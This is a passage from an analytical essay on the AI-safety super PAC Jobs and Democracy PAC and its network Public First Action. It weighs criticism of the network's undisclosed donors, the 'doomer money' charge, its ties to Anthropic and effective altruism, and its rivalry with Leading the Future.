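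The denial, however, dates from the network's launch and was about funding at that time, so it doesn't settle whether Moskovitz gave in 2026, when nearly all the known money arrived. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving later declined to comment for The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on the AI safety movement. Unless new evidence turns up, the fair course is to accept the denial and leave him off any list of the PAC's funders.

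### The argument about transparency

Transformer, which is generally sympathetic to AI safeguards, criticized the network in April for hiding its donors. It reasoned that Anthropic's money could not go to elections, so the $5.5 million that Public First Action had by then sent to its super PACs must have come from other donors who had avoided being named. Transformer found this ironic because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" first on its policy agenda. By Koltai's later figures, the amount sent to the super PACs is more than four times as large.

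Public First Action told Transformer that it has a general policy of not commenting on its donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was working to amplify the public's call for safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". This is a reason to support the group, but it doesn't explain why the donors should be secret. Cohen did address the secrecy, saying that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard".

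He is right about that, and Transformer conceded that the practice is not uncommon. A week after the November election, Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) relayed a Times report on a nonprofit, only weeks old, that had given at least $26 million to several Democratic super PACs. A watchdog group had filed a federal complaint about that nonprofit, so the practice is disputed even if it is common. Public First Action is also older and more open about its purpose than a group formed just before an election.

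A better defense is that disclosure by AI companies helps the public judge whether a product is dangerous, while disclosure by political groups helps prevent corruption, so someone can care about one without campaigning for the other. Transformer raised this point itself but was not persuaded, because both kinds of disclosure let outsiders check what a powerful organization is doing. Public First Action could also argue that some donors need protection, for instance if they work for AI companies that oppose its policies. However, employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all given to its super PACs under their own names.

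Transformer also made an unflattering comparison with Leading the Future, the rival network, whose main donors are on record. Koltai puts their gifts at $125 million. The comparison now needs qualifying, because Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes a finding by Sledge that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke FEC disclosure rules. That finding appears to concern how the group spends its money, not who gives it. Voters can still find out who paid for an attack on Bores, but not who paid for most of the ads supporting him.

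## The charge of "doomer" money and the replies

Critics of the AI safety movement say that a few very rich people who believe advanced AI may kill everyone pay for research groups that publish warnings, fellowships that put staff in congressional offices, advocacy groups that quote the research, and now super PACs that help politicians who act on it. These critics argue that a legislator who hears the same worry from a think tank, an aide, a lobbyist and a campaign donor may mistake it for broad public demand, when the same few people are paying all four.

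The charge is easy to apply to Jobs and Democracy PAC because Brad Carson, who runs it, is also president of ARI, and Coefficient Giving provided more than half of ARI's income in 2024. But the charge is about two years older than the PAC, and most people who make it have been talking about the wider movement.

### From Politico to the Pentagon

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) was the first well-known version of the charge. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. Horizon fellows were working for the three senators leading on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, and in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Open Philanthropy had also given about $97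 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation.

The critics in that article mostly wanted more regulation of AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that Horizon did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the program would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that applicants need not hold any particular worldview.

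Two years later, the charge came from people who wanted less regulation. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium. She estimates that a small circle of donors close to effective altruism has spent more than $1 billion on the risk of an AI catastrophe, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. That sum covers research and advocacy over many years and isn't an estimate of election spending. Carson and Stewart didn't launch their network until November 2025.

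The attacks intensified sharply in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, announced his resignation in posts about AI's dangers that had drawn 173 million views by late September. The heads of several AI companies then called for a slower pace of development. Trump responded on September 14 that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". The administration's main argument was that such ideas would make the United States lose the AI race to China.

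None of those statements mentions Jobs and Democracy PAC or Carson. Other attacks that month also had different targets. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), for example, mainly attacked the experts who want to evaluate AI models for safety and compared them to the people it accuses of censoring social media.

Writers on the left have attacked effective altruism for other reasons. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Futrelle (2026) argues in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that the movement's excesses are far worse than the "doomerism" Trump complains about.

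### What Leading the Future's leaders have said

Two political consultants, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, run Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) describes Vlasto as a former aide to Schumer who also speaks for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Moffatt was digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and heads a Republican consulting firm. Jesse Hunt is the group's spokesman.

Hunt, Moffatt and Vlasto appear to have rarely named Jobs and Democracy PAC in public. They usually talk about their own side. Hunt spoke of "pro-innovation champions" in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and Moffatt told Fox News that the group backs candidates who understand the need for a national framework. Vlasto made the case for acting soon in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). None of these three statements refers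 to Public First, Carson or "doomers". But CNBC also mentions the two networks "trading swipes in interviews", so the leaders have probably criticized Public First by name elsewhere.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an analysis of posts on X, found that Leading the Future took part in the September attacks on the wider movement. Gizmodo, which had no obvious stake in the fight, published one of the earliest criticisms to name Jobs and Democracy PAC. When the network launched, Gizmodo complained that it was about to send the PAC money "from undisclosed donors", but was just as scornful of the money on the other side.

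### Whether the donors belong to the movement and hide it

Several of the PAC's named donors clearly belong to the AI safety movement. Nobody outside the network can say whether the people behind most of its money do too.

Carson replies that his donors come from across the industry. Before Anthropic's first gift, he told The New York Times that he was talking to wealthy people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Gizmodo. In July 2026 he told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had given. This is a good reply to the claim that the network belongs to Anthropic, but a weaker one to the "doomer" charge, because people who fear an AI catastrophe work at all the leading companies. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind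 because of that fear.

Some donors may have cared as much about the rival super PAC as about catastrophe. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the blogger danieleth had predicted that the AI industry would dominate politics, as the crypto industry had, unless something changed. He saw Public First as that change and described its founders as people "worried about the direction of AI".

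Anthropic's history makes it hard to separate company money from movement money. Scribner cites Time magazine's finding of deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders, though neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Dario once shared a home with him. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, according to Politico. These ties could help ideas and trust pass between the two organizations, but they aren't evidence that Open Philanthropy's money reached the PAC.

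The critics are mostly right that the PAC is secretive, since most of its money came from undisclosed donors. The charge is weaker against the wider movement. Weiss-Blatt could trace much of her $1 billion to named donors, and Open Philanthropy itself published its grant to ARI's affiliate. Open Philanthropy has been less open at times. In 2023 its spokesman, Mike Levine, would not tell Politico how much it had spent on Horizon's fellows since the initial grant.

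Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the donors' wealth is irrelevant, because a danger is no less real when rich people worry about it. He is right that a donor list can't show whether AI is dangerous, but legislators can use it to tell whether four groups with the same message reached it separately. The critics say legislators lack this information.

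### Who decides what the groups ask for

ARI says its donors have no role in running it. Nothing in the public record contradicts this, and Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support.

That reply doesn't fully answer the charge, because donors rarely need to give orders. They can choose a group whose leader already agrees with them and stop giving if he changes his mind. Levine said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy also funded people who did not share its worries about catastrophe, but ARI can't be used to test that claim, because Carson does worry about losing control of AI.

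The network's demands are a better test of the "doomer" charge. A donor who expects AI to kill everyone might want to halt its development, or at least require companies to get a government license first. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher and well-known effective altruist, sent around a licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. Public First Action's demands for disclosure, chip controls and state authority over AI are much milder. Carson even told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

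The two networks' positions are also closer than their ads suggest. Leading the Future told CNBC that it supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, for which Governor Kathy Hochul obtained weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties. It spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. So the donors' unusual beliefs have not produced unusual demands. A critic could answer that disclosure laws are only a first step and that stricter rules will follow. Some donors may hope so, but almost any modest law could be called a first step.

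### Whether anyone manufactured the public's concern

Sacks's main evidence is polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely the press can report bad news about technology. A fairer test would compare the United States with other rich democracies where these donors spend little, or compare American opinion before and after the spending.

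Carson says the concern came first. In the launch statement that Built In quoted, he cited "significant public concern about AI and overwhelming voter support for guardrails". Built In also reported a Pew Research Center finding that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, with almost no difference between the parties. Pew's finding came before the PAC's first large campaign, in North Carolina, so the PAC can't have caused that concern. The movement's earlier spending could have, and the poll alone can't rule that out, since successful propaganda would produce the same result.

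If the movement's donors had created the public's unease about AI, one would expect people to fear extinction most, not job loss. Adelstein pointed out that most people's fears, such as cheating, bias and job loss, "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". Carson made a similar argument about voters, who he said wonder whether the economy works for ordinary people or only for tech billionaires (Political Bytes, 2026).

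By September 2026, however, fear of extinction was common too. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Twenty years of warnings from a small, well-funded movement have probably contributed to that fear. But the people who run the AI companies have been giving similar warnings, and Coxon's posts reached a huge audience without a super PAC. Johnston reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found AI gained more importance with the public in one week that month than in the previous year. Jobs and Democracy PAC is unlikely to have caused any of this, because it had finished most of its spending by June.

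Writing for Model Republic, Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". All nine spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts connected to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helps fund it.

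The analysis shows who posted heavily, but not that they were working together. Johnston searched for accounts promoting the attacks, so he was bound to find some, and many people reacting to the same news would also produce a sudden burst of posts. He acknowledges that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, including a few on the left, and that well-funded safety groups also deserve skepticism. Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, is a watchdog that accepts no money from AI companies or their leaders, but it campaigns against those companies' conduct, so it isn't neutral.

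Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, written by Philip Dowdell and published in November 2026, has stronger evidence of payment. Dowdell found more than 80 influencers posting links that passed through the same tracking address, which he connected to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people for clicks. He found at least two dozen AI campaigns. Most favored the industry or attacked its critics, calling some of them "AI doomers", and only three of the promoted articles leaned toward caution. Some of the people who denounced a paid campaign about AI were probably paid to do so. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, but that doesn't show who paid for the rest, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

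### The case that the PAC serves Anthropic

Other critics, more often on the left, say the network serves a company rather than a philosophy. Citation Needed reports that critics have suggested Anthropic is "simply pushing policies that would benefit its business". Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told NPR that the fight between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*). Both companies were planning to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Anthropic spent more than four times as much on lobbying in the first quarter as it had a year earlier.

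An AI company can have clear business reasons to support safety policies. Disclosure rules cost less for a company that already publishes safety reports, and they may burden a competitor that doesn't. Export controls on chips hold back Chinese rivals. A reputation for caution may also attract customers nervous about AI. Raji made a related argument in 2023, warning that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would create costs only for companies "that already have vast resources" and so help smaller ones, though several experts told Politico that they disagreed.

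Some facts don't fit this theory well. Employees of Anthropic's competitors have given money to the network, and Anthropic would have to obey the rules the network wants. Anthropic also barred the use of its own gifts in elections, which is an odd choice if it was trying to buy seats in Congress, though the gifts may have freed other money for elections. According to ArcaMax, the big AI companies all stress that they are independent of the political groups.

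Most of the network's positions are consistent with both explanations, because a worried donor and a self-interested company would both favor them. Licensing is more informative because Anthropic and parts of the movement disagreed about it. While Alstott was promoting licenses in 2023, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". Public First Action's emphasis on disclosure is closer to Clark's position, but this is only slight evidence for the business theory because disclosure is also much easier to get through Congress. A bill that safety advocates wanted and Anthropic opposed would be a better test of Carson's independence.

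Principle and profit may not be separable as motives. Anthropic's founders and early staff could sincerely fear AI, believe that their company is the safest one to build it, and grow rich if it succeeds. They wouldn't have to choose between principle and profit until the two conflicted.

### Objections to its candidates

In March, The Nation (2026) listed Jobs and Democracy PAC as one of Anthropic's super PACs and accused all the AI companies of opposing candidates who promised to take on the AI lobby. Its examples were Nida Allam, who challenged the incumbent Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, and Junaid Ahmed in Illinois. Calling the PAC Anthropic's is too simple, given the terms of the company's gifts, and the PAC has reported no spending in Ahmed's race. But the complaint about Allam is fair, because the PAC spent heavily to help Foushee defeat her, and a voter who wanted a fighter against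 the AI industry could reasonably have preferred Allam.

According to Built In, Carson and Stewart promised at the launch to support candidates who would stand up to anyone trying to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". That promise doesn't explain why the network backed Foushee. A likely reason is that incumbents usually win, and a network that wants to reassure nervous legislators needs victories. By early July, every candidate Public First Action had backed except Bores had won, according to CNBC. Only one of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had lost. These records suggest that both networks often chose candidates who were going to win anyway.

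Some on the left do not regard the two networks as equally bad. *Tracking the Flood of AI Political Spending* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Demand Progress, a progressive group, set up a tracker in June to follow Leading the Future's money in particular.

Supporters of AI safeguards could make a similar complaint about Carson's other organization. Guardrails Alliance's *The endorsed*, a mocking online list of politicians, calls Representative Josh Gottheimer "a reliable opponent of AI safety legislation". ARI PAC donated to Gottheimer in the spring, though the donation was small and may have been meant only to secure a meeting with a sitting member of Congress. Jobs and Democracy PAC did not support him.

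The PAC's spending on Bores, its largest, has drawn a different objection. White told NPR before the primary that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law. Like Adam Kovacevich, she thought both sides were really sending a message to other politicians. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thinks those politicians got the message even though Bores lost. In his view, they no longer much fear Leading the Future, which was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race.

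Calvin's view has some support. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September. However, the group began that quarter with $31.5 million in the bank, so its donors may have thought it had enough.
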